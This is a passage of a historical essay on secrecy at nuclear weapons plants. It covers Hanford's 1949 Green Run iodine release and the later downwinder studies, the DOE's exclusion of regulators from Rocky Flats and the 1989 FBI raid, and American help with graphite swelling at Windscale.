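Healy partly explained the difference by saying that he had planned to use fuel cooled for 20 days and did not know the operators had loaded 16-day fuel. The title of the 1950 report he co-wrote on the test, *Dissolving of Twenty Day Metal at Hanford*, supports him. But losing four days of decay raises the iodine by only about 40%, from 4,000 curies to about 5,600. The recorded figure may also have been too low. In 1992 Maurice Robkin, working on a reconstruction of Hanford's releases, recalculated it as about 11,000 curies.

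Monitoring staff found iodine on vegetation at up to 400 times the permissible level, which Hanford had set to prevent injury to livestock. In animals' thyroids, they found about 80 times the limit. Both limits were set for permanent contamination, whereas this iodine soon decayed, so the multiples overstate the danger. But the levels were still high by later standards. Vegetation in Richland reached 800 picocuries (trillionths of a curie) per gram, and federal guidance from 1990 says officials should consider restricting food above 50.

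Inside the plant, people picked up iodine on their shoes and set off the radiation counters at the doors. Healy was so unpopular that he stayed away from his office there for two weeks. Every manager on the site was calling Parker.

In his report for December, Parker called the risk to personnel "negligible". But he added that the radioactivity had come close to significant levels and had not spread as predicted, and that his staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests". This was a real check by a safety chief with some independence, but it came after the release and inside the organisation that had carried it out. GAO found no sign that anyone at the time had estimated the radiation dose to the public.

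The intelligence gained seems modest. The aircraft detected the gases more than 100 miles from the chimney, and the test report estimated that good weather could have extended that range up to tenfold. But contaminated equipment made many readings hard to interpret, and plutonium plants release too little radioactivity for a plane to detect from outside Soviet airspace. ACHRE found no mention of the Green Run in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. A secret 1952 AEC report on detecting plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine surveys and mentioned the Green Run only in a list of past uses of a particular instrument.

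### The larger routine releases

The Green Run was almost certainly Hanford's largest one-day release, but it accounted for only about 1% of the iodine the plant released into the air in the 1940s. During 1945, ordinary production at Hanford released more than 45,000 curies a month, so the Green Run equaled about five days of routine releases that year.

| Release | Iodine-131 (curies) | Source |
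|---|---|---|
| Green Run, predicted | almost 4,000 | GAO |
| Green Run, recorded | about 7,800 | GAO |
| Green Run, recalculated in 1992 | about 11,000 | Robkin, cited by GAO |
| Hanford, a typical month in 1945 | over 45,000 | GAO |
| Windscale fire, later estimate | about 49,000 | McNally and colleagues |
| Hanford, 1944 to 1947 | nearly 685,000 | ACHRE |

The Green Run became famous because it was deliberate, but Hanford's routine releases were a much greater danger to health. ACHRE estimated that the Green Run would cause 0.04 fatal cancers among 30,000 exposed people, or roughly one chance in 25 of a single death. For Hanford's early operations, it estimated 1.6 thyroid cancers among only 3,200 people. The second figure counts cases rather than deaths, and most people survive thyroid cancer, but the routine releases still clearly posed the larger risk.

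Officials worked hard to keep the routine releases secret, even while measuring them. In 1946 they wanted to know how much iodine farm animals near the site were taking in. Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, later described how two security agents took him round farms in the Yakima valley as "Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture". He pretended to be testing an instrument that measured the health and vigour of livestock, and held the probe over the animal's thyroid when the farmer looked away. The agents used "smooth talk and flattery", and every farmer cooperated.

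Herde gave two reasons for the deception. News of a regional iodine problem would have had "a tremendous public relations impact", and other radioactive materials in the animals might have mattered to national defence. The survey was sensible, and an outside safety inspector might well have asked for one, but the farmers who supplied the animals learned nothing from it.

During the war, secrecy had also prevented Hanford from preparing for an accident. Officials at DuPont, which ran the plant before General Electric, proposed a practice evacuation. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, refused because a drill "would cause a complete breakdown in the security of the project". He was probably right that a mass evacuation would have made people wonder what the plant was for, but it meant that in a serious accident the workers would have had to evacuate without having practised.

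### What Hanford's scientists did not know about milk

Hanford's scientists knew that iodine settled on grass and collected in the thyroids of grazing animals. They did not realise in 1949 that cows passed it into their milk, or that milk would be children's main source of exposure. Gamertsfelder said they had thought the danger was breathing iodine in. Their biologists were feeding iodine to sheep to find out how much caused damage, and Healy thought this concern with animals had distracted them from the risk to people. When he went to England for the review of the Windscale fire, he thought the British limits for iodine in milk were far too strict until he saw how the British had derived them.

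Healy believed that if Parker had known about the danger from milk, he would have fought the Green Run and it would never have taken place. If Healy was right, the release went ahead more because of ignorance than because of secrecy. Secrecy alone also does not explain the children's exposure. If the AEC had announced the release, its experts could have told people to stay indoors with their windows closed, but they would not have known to warn parents against giving their children local milk.

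A warning would still have been useful. Hanford staff knew that contaminated grass could hurt livestock, so they could have advised farmers to keep their animals inside on stored feed. Any cows still grazing in December would then have taken in less iodine, which would have protected the people who drank their milk even though nobody understood the connection. Residents could also have left or objected to the plan. Because the release was secret, people downwind had none of these choices, and the planners could not claim that any of them had agreed to the risk.

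ACHRE accepted that the purpose of the Green Run had to be secret, because the Soviet Union, had it known, might have found ways to hide its plants from American instruments. It said it could not judge whether officials could have warned the public without revealing that purpose. A notice that the plant would release radioactive gas overnight need not have mentioned the Air Force. But people would probably have asked what the plant released on other nights, and the truthful answer would have exposed a much larger secret.

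The government also could not plead ignorance after the late 1950s. ACHRE says that scientists worked out shortly after the Green Run that iodine reached people through milk, while Healy dated the discovery to the Windscale fire. Even if Healy was right, people at Hanford understood by the late 1950s how the iodine had reached local children, but the government did not tell the families until 1986. Telling them in the late 1950s would have been too late to prevent exposure to the iodine from the 1940s, which had long since decayed, but people with thyroid trouble and their doctors could have used the information.

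### How the story came out

Karen Dorn Steele of the *Spokesman-Review* in Spokane was the first reporter to cover the releases in detail. In 1984 an engineer at one of Hanford's plants called to tell her that the plant was unsafe and that 40 kilograms of plutonium were missing from its accounts. The engineer told her which reports to ask for, and she filed her first FOIA request for them. In the Nuclear Museum's *Karen Dorn Steele's Interview*, she recalls that an FBI agent then came to the newsroom to ask why she was interested in missing plutonium.

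Steele soon met Tom Bailie, a farmer from across the river, who drove her round to meet his neighbours. One couple kept a map of people nearby who had died of cancer or heart attacks. Others described losing more than 100 lambs in early 1962, some born without eyes. Her editors were suspicious at first because officials had always called Hanford perfectly safe. They let her go ahead only after she found documents showing that accidents had affected the area. Her first major story about the downwinders, as the residents came to call themselves, ran in July 1985.

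Steele's newspaper also requested Hanford's environmental monitoring reports, as did a Washington environmental group and the Hanford Education Action League (HEAL), a campaign group in Spokane. Steele remembers the government arguing in court that the reports might give away the secret of the bomb. The requesters replied that they wanted to know what had left the site, not how to build a bomb.

In February 1986 the Department of Energy gave in and began releasing documents, which eventually ran to tens of thousands of pages. Tim Connor of HEAL, who was going through them with Steele and others, found a monitoring report from December 1949 with a drawing of a huge plume of iodine.

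The rest took years to come out, because people could request a document only after they had found a reference to it. The department released most of the 1950 test report in May 1989. In 1991 the Air Force declassified a few more passages, one of which mentioned "previous tests". HEAL requested the document cited in that passage, a report on the survey flights, and received most of it in August 1992. Nuclear Monitor reported that the department's Oak Ridge office then refused to release the same document to people in Tennessee, although anyone in Washington state could read it.

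Documents declassified in 1987 revealed an earlier deliberate release. In December 1944 the Army released several hundred curies of iodine at Hanford to test how far the wind would carry it and whether instruments could detect it. The detailed records were later lost or destroyed, so nobody can say where the iodine went. Healy was working at Hanford by then, but fifty years later he still believed the Green Run was the only intentional release.

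Parts of the test report were still classified in 1993 because the Air Force said releasing them could compromise its missions. GAO staff read these passages for Congress and found nothing to suggest that the test was a trial of radiological weapons or an experiment on people. This was useful evidence against the worst suspicions, but residents could not check it themselves.

### The health studies and the lawsuits

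After the documents were released in 1986, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) asked a panel of independent scientists to review them. Two large studies followed. Researchers began the first, a dose reconstruction, in 1987 and reported their results in 1994. They used the plant's records to estimate how much radioactive material had escaped, then modelled how the wind and the food chain had carried it to people. They also wrote software to estimate an individual's dose.

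Researchers found that iodine-131 accounted for more than 90% of the dose from Hanford and that most people received their dose mainly through milk. According to their preliminary estimates, infants living downwind from 1945 to 1947 may have received doses above modern limits. In 1991 the researchers estimated that 450,000 curies of iodine were released over three years in the mid-1940s, but the later estimate for 1944 to 1947 was 685,000. An increase this large gave little reason to trust the official numbers, although researchers trying to protect Hanford would have been unlikely to raise them.

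The Department of Energy, which owned Hanford, initially paid for the dose reconstruction, and a laboratory belonging to Battelle, a Hanford contractor, did the work. To make the study more independent, a panel chosen by university deans directed it, and CDC took over its management in 1993.

In the second study, researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle investigated whether the iodine had caused thyroid disease. Congress ordered the study, which ran from 1989 to 2002. According to CDC's *HTDS Guide*, earlier research on radiation and the thyroid involved people in very different circumstances, such as patients who received much higher doses over a few days. Many people near Hanford received smaller doses over several years.

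The researchers examined about 3,400 people who had been young children during the main releases. They estimated each person's thyroid dose using the dose reconstruction software and information from the participants. If Hanford's iodine had caused much disease, people with higher doses should have had more of it. They found no such pattern for thyroid cancer or other thyroid diseases.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out that the iodine harmed some people. The researchers were estimating doses from half a century earlier, and errors in those estimates can hide a small increase.

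Many residents blamed Hanford for their illnesses long before the results came out. At a public meeting in 1994, Bailie showed ACHRE a "death mile" on a map and said that every family there had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer. June Casey, a student in Walla Walla at the time of the Green Run, became exhausted that winter, and her hair fell out and never grew back. When she first read about the release in 1988, she thought it might explain what had happened to her. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* states as fact that the release caused long-term health problems for many people.

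The evidence does not support that claim about the Green Run itself. ACHRE considered doses from releases of this kind generally too low to cause immediate illness, and its estimate of 0.04 deaths is hard to reconcile with widespread cancer. A map of deaths among neighbours cannot show that an area is unusual, because cancer and heart attacks are common everywhere. But the residents' distrust was reasonable. For forty years the government had told them that Hanford was safe while keeping the measurements secret, and it was now paying for the studies of how much harm it had done.

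In 1995, ACHRE doubted that people like Bailie would believe any federally funded study, however good. It considered this distrust a harm in itself, because secrecy had deprived these people of any reassurance the study might offer. When the results came out seven years later, many downwinders rejected them.

By then thousands of residents had sued the contractors, DuPont and General Electric. One of the residents' lawyers told the Nuclear Museum that the government had agreed to cover the companies' liabilities. The first trial, in 2005, dealt with six test cases, and the jury awarded damages to two people who had had thyroid cancer. Most of the other claims were dismissed or settled for small sums, the last of them in 2015.

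## Rocky Flats, up to 1989: inspectors refused entry on security grounds

Officials at Windscale and Hanford measured the radioactivity that escaped but kept their reports from the public. At Rocky Flats, the DOE went further and kept outside inspectors from seeing much of the plant. For most of the 1980s, it disputed that environmental law gave the inspectors any right to enter.

### What the plant made and which laws applied

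From 1952 to 1989, workers at Rocky Flats made pits, the plutonium cores that set off nuclear weapons. The plant stood 16 miles north-west of Denver and had about 6,000 employees in its last years. Its purpose was secret at first. Until 1955 officials called it an "atomic plant", which suggested that it produced energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*. In 1959 staff discovered that drums of waste were leaking radioactive material onto an open field. Nobody admitted this publicly until 1970, when the wind spread contaminated soil across the Denver area.

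Dow Chemical ran the plant until 1975, when Rockwell International took over. The government repaid the contractor's costs, protected it from most financial risks and added a profit that depended on officials' subjective ratings of its work. Making pits left solvents, oils and sludge, much of it mixed with radioactive material. Some of the waste came from a 1969 fire that destroyed parts of the plant, which had also had a plutonium fire in 1957.

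The two federal laws that mattered most were the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) and the Clean Water Act. RCRA, which Congress passed in 1976, made it illegal from November 1980 to store, treat or dispose of hazardous waste without a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, could issue the permit or authorise a state to do so. An existing plant could keep running while officials considered its application, but it had to tell them what it was doing with its waste. The Clean Water Act required another permit for discharges into streams.

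Neither law covered purely radioactive waste, which the DOE still regulated itself. This limited the later criminal investigation, conducted over two and a half years by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. In its report, Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) described a prosecutor's advice that, under a Supreme Court ruling, no federal law stopped the DOE or its contractors from putting radioactive waste straight into a reservoir. The jurors heard testimony that radioactive material had reached drinking-water supplies, but they could not charge anyone over it, so the criminal case against the plant was largely about chemicals.

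### The dispute over the waste law

In 1982 the DOE set up its own hazardous-waste programme, which copied RCRA's requirements but left out EPA oversight. In December 1983 its general counsel wrote that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the weapons plants from RCRA altogether. An environmental group challenged this view in a case about another DOE plant, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and in 1984 a federal judge ruled that RCRA did cover ordinary hazardous waste at the department's sites.

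The DOE then argued that it alone had authority over mixed waste, meaning hazardous waste that also contained radioactive material. When it applied for a RCRA permit for Rocky Flats in November 1985, it left out mixed waste. The Colorado Department of Health, which shared responsibility for enforcing the law, objected the next month. After seven months of talks, the DOE agreed that outsiders could regulate mixed waste with low levels of radioactivity, but not mixed waste with higher levels. In May 1987 it conceded that EPA could regulate the hazardous part of all mixed waste.

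That summer, lawyers for the DOE and Rockwell found another exemption. A federal appeals court had just decided, in a case about the mining industry, that some materials a factory planned to reuse were not waste. The lawyers said this applied to the plant's "residues", mixed wastes that Rockwell was keeping in case somebody could recover the plutonium. Rockwell had about 4,500 drums of residues by 1989, and some had been stored for more than 20 years. Many held incinerator ash. Dow had spent $50 million in 1971 trying to develop a way to treat the ash, but had failed.

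The DOE's revised application of October 1987 did not disclose the residues. The department refused to tell the state how many barrels there were, how long they had been there or which hazardous chemicals they contained. In 1990, after the FBI search, Judge Lewis Babcock rejected the argument because nobody was about to reuse the material.

The DOE had some legal basis for resisting. The Atomic Energy Act gave it authority over radioactive material, and EPA did not formally say that RCRA covered all mixed waste until July 1986. But the department gave ground one category of waste at a time, and EPA and state inspectors spent years arguing for their right to inspect. RCRA also let the president exempt a federal plant in the national interest, so the DOE had a lawful way to put security first. It never requested an exemption for Rocky Flats. To get one, it would have had to tell the White House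 which rules the plant could not meet, and the president would have had to take responsibility for letting the plant break them.

### Who was checking the plant

According to Special Grand Jury 89-2, the DOE refused almost all requests by EPA and state inspectors to enter from January 1985 until the FBI search, citing national security or the inspectors' lack of jurisdiction. In 1987, for example, the DOE applied for a permit to burn radioactive and hazardous waste in a new type of incinerator but refused to let EPA inspect it, so EPA could not check whether Rockwell had accurately described the incinerator's design and performance.

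A security objection was harder to challenge than a jurisdictional one. An inspector could ask a court to settle a dispute about jurisdiction, as happened in Tennessee, but an inspector without access to the secrets could not judge whether a visit would expose them.

The refusals were less complete than the jurors' wording suggests. In December 1988 regulators objected to a bag of beryllium dust, a toxic metal, in a closet at the plant. EPA inspectors also got in before early 1989 and told the DOE and Rockwell that they were storing banned wastes. The Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (1993) reports one worker's testimony that his foreman had told him to put concrete caps on soft blocks of waste to fool inspectors. The foreman would have had no reason to do this unless he expected some inspectors. Still, the visits were occasional and limited to places the owner had agreed to show,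 which made them a poor substitute for a right of entry.

With outsiders mostly excluded, the DOE's local office was the main check on Rockwell, which ran a plant with thousands of employees. The office had about 55 employees when a new manager arrived in November 1985. Only two of them worked on safety and the environment, both part time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* gives a slightly higher figure from congressional investigators, who counted the equivalent of two full-time workers on environmental oversight for much of Rockwell's tenure.

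The DOE office got its facts from Rockwell and made no serious attempt to verify them. Its new manager signed the 1985 permit application without reading it, less than a week after he arrived. When Rockwell wanted to tell EPA, the state, a reporter or a citizens' group something, it usually drafted a letter. A DOE employee then had the letter retyped on the department's letterhead and posted it. Recipients could easily have mistaken the contractor's account for DOE's own judgement.

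Rockwell also drafted the reports that set its own bonuses. The DOE manager adopted them with almost no changes, and the regional office in Albuquerque approved them. From 1985 to 1989 the bonus criteria did not include obeying environmental law, so the easiest way for Rockwell to earn millions of dollars was to concentrate on weapons production.

Even inspectors from the Department of Energy, which owned the plant, could have trouble getting access. John Krupar, one of its inspectors, told the grand jury that Rockwell's manager at the plant had built a fence to keep him away from the waste blocks after he reported leaks. A foreign government could not have learned how to make a bomb from leaking sludge.

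The department did become stricter towards the end. Safety violations closed the plant's main plutonium reprocessing building for four months from October 1988. In December the department published a study that listed 32 new safety problems and called the groundwater contamination at Rocky Flats the greatest single environmental hazard at any of the department's plants. So six months before the FBI arrived, Colorado residents could learn from the department itself that the site was badly polluted.

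### What the regulators already knew

For some of the worst practices, the DOE's refusal to let EPA and the state in only partly explains why the regulators failed.

| Practice | What Rockwell did | What outside regulators knew before the FBI search |
|---|---|---|
| Waste blocks | Stored thousands outdoors, many of them soft or leaking | Rockwell told the state in December 1987 |
| Waste-water spraying | Sprayed far more than the ground could absorb, partly over old waste trenches | EPA knew about the trenches by summer 1988, but not about the runoff |
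| Chromic acid spill | Sprayed the acid onto frozen ground | Rockwell told both agencies six days after the spill |
| Residues | Kept about 4,500 drums | The DOE would not reveal their number, age or contents |
| Building 771 incinerator | Burned hazardous and mixed waste without a RCRA permit | The DOE had told the state that it burned no hazardous waste there |

The waste blocks were an attempt to get rid of sludge from the plant's evaporation ponds. Workers mixed it with cement to make "pondcrete", poured this into large cardboard boxes with plastic liners, and moved the boxes outdoors to harden. A second product, "saltcrete", contained salts from waste treatment. Rockwell made more than 17,000 pondcrete and saltcrete blocks between 1986 and June 1989, and a pondcrete block could weigh 1,800 pounds.

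Many of the blocks never set and stayed as soft as modelling clay, and the boxes collapsed under the weight of those stacked on top. Rockwell had planned to bury the blocks in Nevada, but in 1987 staff at the burial site learned that they contained banned substances, so Rockwell stopped the shipments and the blocks piled up. One burst in May 1988. The DOE turned down Rockwell's requests for money to reprocess the soft blocks or build shelters over them. Rockwell had mentioned the outdoor storage in a permit application five months earlier, but the state official responsible for that part of the plant learned of it only when the waste spilled.

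Rockwell sprayed its treated sewage water onto fields to avoid sending it directly downstream towards the reservoirs of the towns of Broomfield and Westminster, because it feared how the public would react. From 1987 to 1989 it sprayed an average of 68 million gallons a year onto 17 acres, enough to cover them about 12 feet deep. Even in the driest summer months, no more than 35% soaked in. The rest ran into creeks and on towards the same reservoirs. Rockwell kept spraying during blizzards, and the equipment was buried under mounds of ice.

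Some of this water fell on trenches containing uranium-contaminated sludge and plutonium-contaminated debris and washed unknown amounts of contamination into the groundwater. EPA found out in the summer of 1988 but did not ask about it until January 1990. Nobody from EPA ever inspected the spraying system or its records, and the responsible state official did not visit the field.

In February 1989 chromic acid, which is toxic, leaked from a production building into the sewage works. Workers noticed a green, faintly glowing liquid. Rockwell sprayed it over snow and ice before finding out what it was, and ignored a DOE employee who asked it to stop. It told the regulators only after the liquid had passed through the sewage works. The spill involved no weapons secrets, and the jurors thought that Rockwell had been trying to avoid bad publicity.

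EPA was slow partly because it could not fine or sue the DOE, another federal agency. EPA's regional supervisor for hazardous waste admitted to the jurors that it would never have let a private company break the law so badly for so long. It would have gone to court for fines and an order to stop. The state had less excuse. Its health department knew by November 1985 that the plant was violating both laws, but it neither told the public nor pursued criminal charges.

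Secrecy therefore explains some of these failures much better than others. Without entry or honest answers, regulators could not have known what was in the residue drums or what Rockwell was burning, but they did little about the waste blocks and the spraying even though they knew enough to act.

### How the FBI built its case

The evidence that got investigators into the plant came mostly from people and documents the DOE did not control. In 1986 Jim Stone, a former employee, gave the FBI documents about Rockwell's practices. That July a DOE official wrote an internal memo that treated a new agreement with the regulators as a useful distraction from "how really bad the site is". According to *Rocky Flats Raid and Closure*, in A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado, the memo became public at a congressional hearing in 1987 and helped start the investigation. FBI agent Jon Lipsky worked on the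 investigation with William Smith of the EPA.

The FBI relied mainly on the RCRA permit application and other documents that the DOE and Rockwell had already given to the state health department. The jurors thought that comparing what these documents included with what they left out was enough to show that the plant was breaking the law.

Lipsky and Smith also wanted to know whether Rockwell was secretly burning waste. In December 1988 the FBI flew over the plant at night with infrared equipment and recorded a warm plume above Building 771. The investigators put all this into a 116-page affidavit to get the warrant.

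On 6 June 1989 Lipsky went to Rocky Flats for what the staff thought was a briefing on ecoterrorism (Young, 2026, *Fifty for 150*). Dozens of FBI and EPA investigators followed him in. The FBI had never raided another federal agency before. Over the next 18 days more than 120 investigators searched 31 buildings and took samples, photographs and 135 boxes of records. Other investigators took 49 boxes from the DOE's office in Albuquerque.

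Colorado's governor, Roy Romer, had toured the plant twice and thought its problems were in the past. He learned of the search only that afternoon, and said he could no longer assure people that the plant was in order. But Attorney General Dick Thornburgh said the investigation did not signal any major new safety or health concern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Plant Target of Federal Raid*.

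The Justice Department also said the search did not endanger national security, because the investigators were examining hazardous waste, not the sensitive manufacturing processes. This is strong evidence against the DOE's main reason for refusing entry. If more than a hundred investigators could spend 18 days examining the plant's waste without exposing how it made bomb parts, a few waste inspectors could probably have examined it without exposing that either, at least with an escort and limits on where they could go.

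### The incinerator

Investigators suspected Rockwell of burning toxic waste in an incinerator that regulators thought was closed, and of dumping polluted water after dark. The Christian Science Monitor reported that prosecutors felt they could prove none of the most important allegations, including the burning, partly because few employees would cooperate. Secret burning at night still became the best-known accusation against Rocky Flats, and many later accounts treat it as fact.

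Rocky Flats Facts' *Suspicions Confirmed*, by a former insider, offers another explanation for the infrared image. Fans pushed huge volumes of air out through the building's chimney, and on a December night that air would be much warmer than its surroundings whether or not anyone was burning waste. Steam cleaning may have warmed it further. The incinerator's own gases passed through coolers before they reached the chimney, so burning would have added little heat. The author plainly sides with the plant, but says that an expert who advised the Justice Department also expected the heat to have come from the building. If they are right, the flight could not have shown whether the incinerator was running.

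The prosecutors did agree with the jurors that Rockwell had burned hazardous waste there in earlier years, writing in a memorandum to the court that hazardous wastes "were indeed treated in the Building 771 incinerator". The jurors found that Rockwell had regularly burned both hazardous and mixed waste there from 1980 to 1989 without a RCRA permit. In November 1985, managers from both Rockwell and the DOE had signed an application denying that such waste was burned there.

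The state had given the incinerator an air-pollution permit in August 1985. Rocky Flats Facts presents this as proof that the incinerator operated legally. The permit shows that the state knew about the incinerator and had approved burning paper, plastic and cloth contaminated with radioactive material, but it did not replace the permit that RCRA required for hazardous waste. According to the jurors, the DOE and Rockwell knew from their own engineering studies that they could not modify the incinerator to meet RCRA's standards.

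The prosecutors brought no charges over the burning because the DOE had "endorsed and directed" it. Baird's *The secret's out* reports that the U.S. Attorney's office in Colorado, which led the prosecution, later argued that the burning was not illegal because the rules were in dispute. The decision not to charge may have been sound legal caution, since juries are reluctant to convict people for breaking an unclear rule. But the DOE had created much of the dispute by contesting the law for years, and its contractor then benefited from the uncertainty.

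Westword's *The Rocky Flats Grand Jury's Files Have Gone Missing* (2019) mentions plutonium that is still unaccounted for, but gives no amount or source. A gap in a plant's accounts does not show how much plutonium escaped, because it can include measurement errors and metal stuck in pipes. The energy secretary suspended production in late 1989 because there was too much plutonium in the ventilation ducts. The grand jury did not investigate that plutonium.

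### The plea and the jurors' report

The grand jury began work on 1 August 1989. Its 23 members met for a week each month and heard more than 100 witnesses. By August 1991 they wanted to indict five Rockwell managers, three DOE managers, Rockwell itself and EG&G, the contractor that had replaced it in 1990. They did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating a settlement with Rockwell for nine months.

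In November 1991 U.S. Attorney Mike Norton and lead prosecutor Ken Fimberg told the jurors that the settlement would not charge any individuals and that they could not issue a report. Fimberg had argued hard for a report, but Justice Department officials in Washington had overruled him on the grounds that the law let a special grand jury report only on organised crime. The judge, Sherman Finesilver, had told the jurors at the start that they could write a report.

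The jurors refused to approve the settlement. They wrote their own indictments, which Norton would not sign. They also wrote a report, signed by 19 of them, that accused Rockwell, EG&G and the DOE of running a continuing criminal enterprise and recommended closing the plant.

On 26 March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours, most of them over pondcrete and spraying. It paid $18.5 million, one of the largest pollution fines up to then. A House subcommittee calculated that Rockwell had earned $4 million more than that for running the plant from 1987 to 1989, when the crimes took place.

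The subcommittee thought the Justice Department had settled too quickly and given up the chance to charge individuals. A senior prosecutor in Denver had wanted a fine of $20 million to $30 million and misdemeanour guilty pleas from some managers, while lawyers in Washington had at first thought $1 million to $6 million might be enough. The department replied that it had made sound judgements on the evidence and had never gone easy on anyone. Schlegel reported in *Rocky Flats Investigation* (1993) that by January 1993 three congressional committees were looking into the department's handling of Rocky Flats and other environmental cases.

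Prosecutors faced real obstacles to a tougher outcome. Besides the uncooperative witnesses and the gap in the law on radioactive waste, Congress had exempted the DOE from the ordinary workplace-safety rules, so prosecutors could not use their evidence of danger to workers. Rockwell could also say that the DOE had known about its conduct and approved it. According to Westword's *Trouble at Plutoniumville*, prosecutors declined to charge the three DOE officials because the officials' conduct reflected the department's "culture" and singling them out would be unfair. Self-regulation thus protected both Rockwell, because the DOE had approved its conduct, and the DOE's staff, because they had followed their department's habits.

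Norton and Fimberg told the jurors that parts of their report lacked evidence and that it skipped hard legal questions. The Los Angeles Times agreed that the report was simplistic, but blamed the government for refusing to help the jurors write it. One juror, Ken Peck, was a lawyer who had campaigned over Rocky Flats before, though other jurors insisted that he had not led them.

The report is therefore more reliable on who inspected what than on who was guilty of a crime. The prosecutors supported its main finding about oversight in their memorandum, which described a DOE culture of "disdain for and hostility to outside regulation" and said the local office had identified with Rockwell when it should have regulated the company. They had less reason than the jurors to exaggerate, since a harsh account made their settlement look weak.

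Finesilver kept the jurors' report secret. In September 1992 *Westword*, a Denver weekly, published an account of it based on what several jurors had told its reporter, and the jurors then faced an investigation for the leak. The *Rocky Mountain News* and other news organisations asked the court for the grand jury's documents. Finesilver (1992) considered their request in *In re Grand Jury Proceedings*. The public received a redacted version of the report in January 1993. Complete copies later circulated among campaigners and appeared on the internet.

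### The risk to people nearby

The jurors said at the start of their report that they had not tried to find out whether the plant's crimes had endangered workers or residents. Prosecutors said that none of the offences in the plea had released pollution that would imminently endanger anyone outside the plant. The U.S. Attorney's office accepted that a plume of contaminated groundwater existed, but said that it did not yet "pose a near-term serious threat" to reservoirs three miles downstream. The DOE's 1988 ranking of the groundwater as its worst environmental hazard does not contradict this, because the water was badly polluted and moving towards the towns' supplies but could harm people only once it reached them.

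The prosecutors had some interest in playing down the danger. As they drafted their memorandum, one Justice Department lawyer worried that its tone was too harsh and that readers might ask how the government could say there appeared to be no effects outside the site.

The Colorado health department later sponsored a reconstruction of the plant's past releases, which found that the risk to the public had been low. Residents had reason to be sceptical, because the department was one of the regulators the jurors had criticised. But its study examined public exposure directly, which the criminal case did not.

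In 2005 a federal health agency concluded that the contamination left on the site would not be a public health hazard as long as access remained restricted. It advised officials to carefully review any plan to admit the public. By then a contractor had nearly finished a $7 billion clean-up. In 2006 the DOE, EPA and the state declared the outer land safe for unrestricted use. Most of it became a wildlife refuge, which opened to visitors in September 2018.

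In the Alliance of Nuclear Workers Advocacy Groups' *Petition for Disclosure of Certain Documents Provided to Special Federal Grand Jury* (2019), seven campaign groups questioned whether officials had looked hard enough, objecting that workers had taken only five soil samples from each 30-acre block and mixed them into one. This method gives a reasonable average for dust that the wind has spread widely, which matters most to somebody walking across the land, but it is a poor way to find a buried drum. In 2024 the chemist Michael Ketterer said in an affidavit that strong winds were still carrying plutonium from the site into nearby neighbourhoods, but a federal judge allowed work on a trail there to go ahead. Ketterer's evidence shows that some plutonium is moving, but the danger depends on how much people breathe in.

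### The missing files

The groups believed the evidence the grand jury had collected was the best guide to any forgotten waste. Investigators had gathered more than 760 boxes of documents, about three and a half million pages, and much of it was ordinary business records about where the contractors had put things. In January 2019 the groups asked a federal court to release these records, but not the jurors' deliberations or the witnesses' testimony.

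That July the U.S. Attorney's office in Denver told them that it could not find the files. According to EcoWatch, 62 to 65 boxes were missing, and the Justice Department had last confirmed having them in 2004. Some other papers from the case had already turned up in the Denver Public Library, where Finesilver had donated more than 180 boxes of his own papers. When a librarian began cataloguing them in 2009, he found versions of the grand jury's report marked as not for public release. The court asked the library to return everything on Rocky Flats, and the library did.

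In September 2019 the judge refused to order the government to produce the business records because the groups had cited no law giving them a right to see the records (Lexis Legal News, 2019). In March 2020 the judge gave the government 60 days to say whether it had the documents. The case closed on 23 October 2020 (Lexis Legal News, 2020), with the records still unreleased.

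## Whether secrecy made the plants less safe or only hid the danger

Secrecy kept people from learning about dangers at Windscale, Hanford and Rocky Flats. It is harder to say whether it also made those plants more dangerous. All three handled large amounts of radioactive material under pressure to make weapons, and they might have had the same accidents even if their files had been public.

Secrecy could cause an accident by keeping engineers from learning what others already know, or by stopping staff at one plant from hearing what went wrong at another. It could also let managers avoid defending their decisions to outsiders, so that a bad practice continues because nobody with the power to stop it asks about it. If missing knowledge caused an accident, the records should show that someone had that knowledge and that a secrecy rule held it back. If a lack of outside questions caused it,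 the records should show that the staff knew about the danger and carried on.

### What the Americans told the British about Wigner energy

Windscale is the best case for examining whether secrecy kept a plant's designers from knowledge they needed. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, but the Americans kept them out of its graphite research and let only one of them, James Chadwick, visit its reactors. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then ended most of the exchange of nuclear information between the two countries.

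In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed on nine subjects they could still discuss. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, Lovett (1948) assured a congressional committee that the test would be whether an exchange promoted American security. He added that "we stand to learn more than we give."

One of the nine subjects was the design of natural-uranium reactors "in which the power generated is not wasted", according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948). Read literally, this excluded the Windscale piles, which released all their heat through a chimney. But Walter Zinn, who ran the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, visited Britain under this heading in the early summer of 1948 with two colleagues from the AEC, one of them from Hanford. He told the British that graphite under neutron bombardment swells at right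 angles to the direction of extrusion, not along it.

When the British engineers recalculated with Zinn's data, they found that their reactor would not work. Builders were already machining the graphite. The engineers turned the blocks on end and left gaps so the graphite could swell sideways. American help corrected a serious mistake two years before the first pile started up.

The British had also heard from Edward Teller, the American physicist, that a sudden release of stored energy might ignite a fuel rod. He warned scientists at Harwell before Pile No. 1 started in October 1950. Accounts usually date the warning to 1948, though Teller remembered holding discussions in England in the summer of 1949. A Harwell physicist who had worked at Los Alamos gave a similar warning. The designers thought the risk slight compared with that of a water-cooled reactor, which could run out of control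 if it lost its water.

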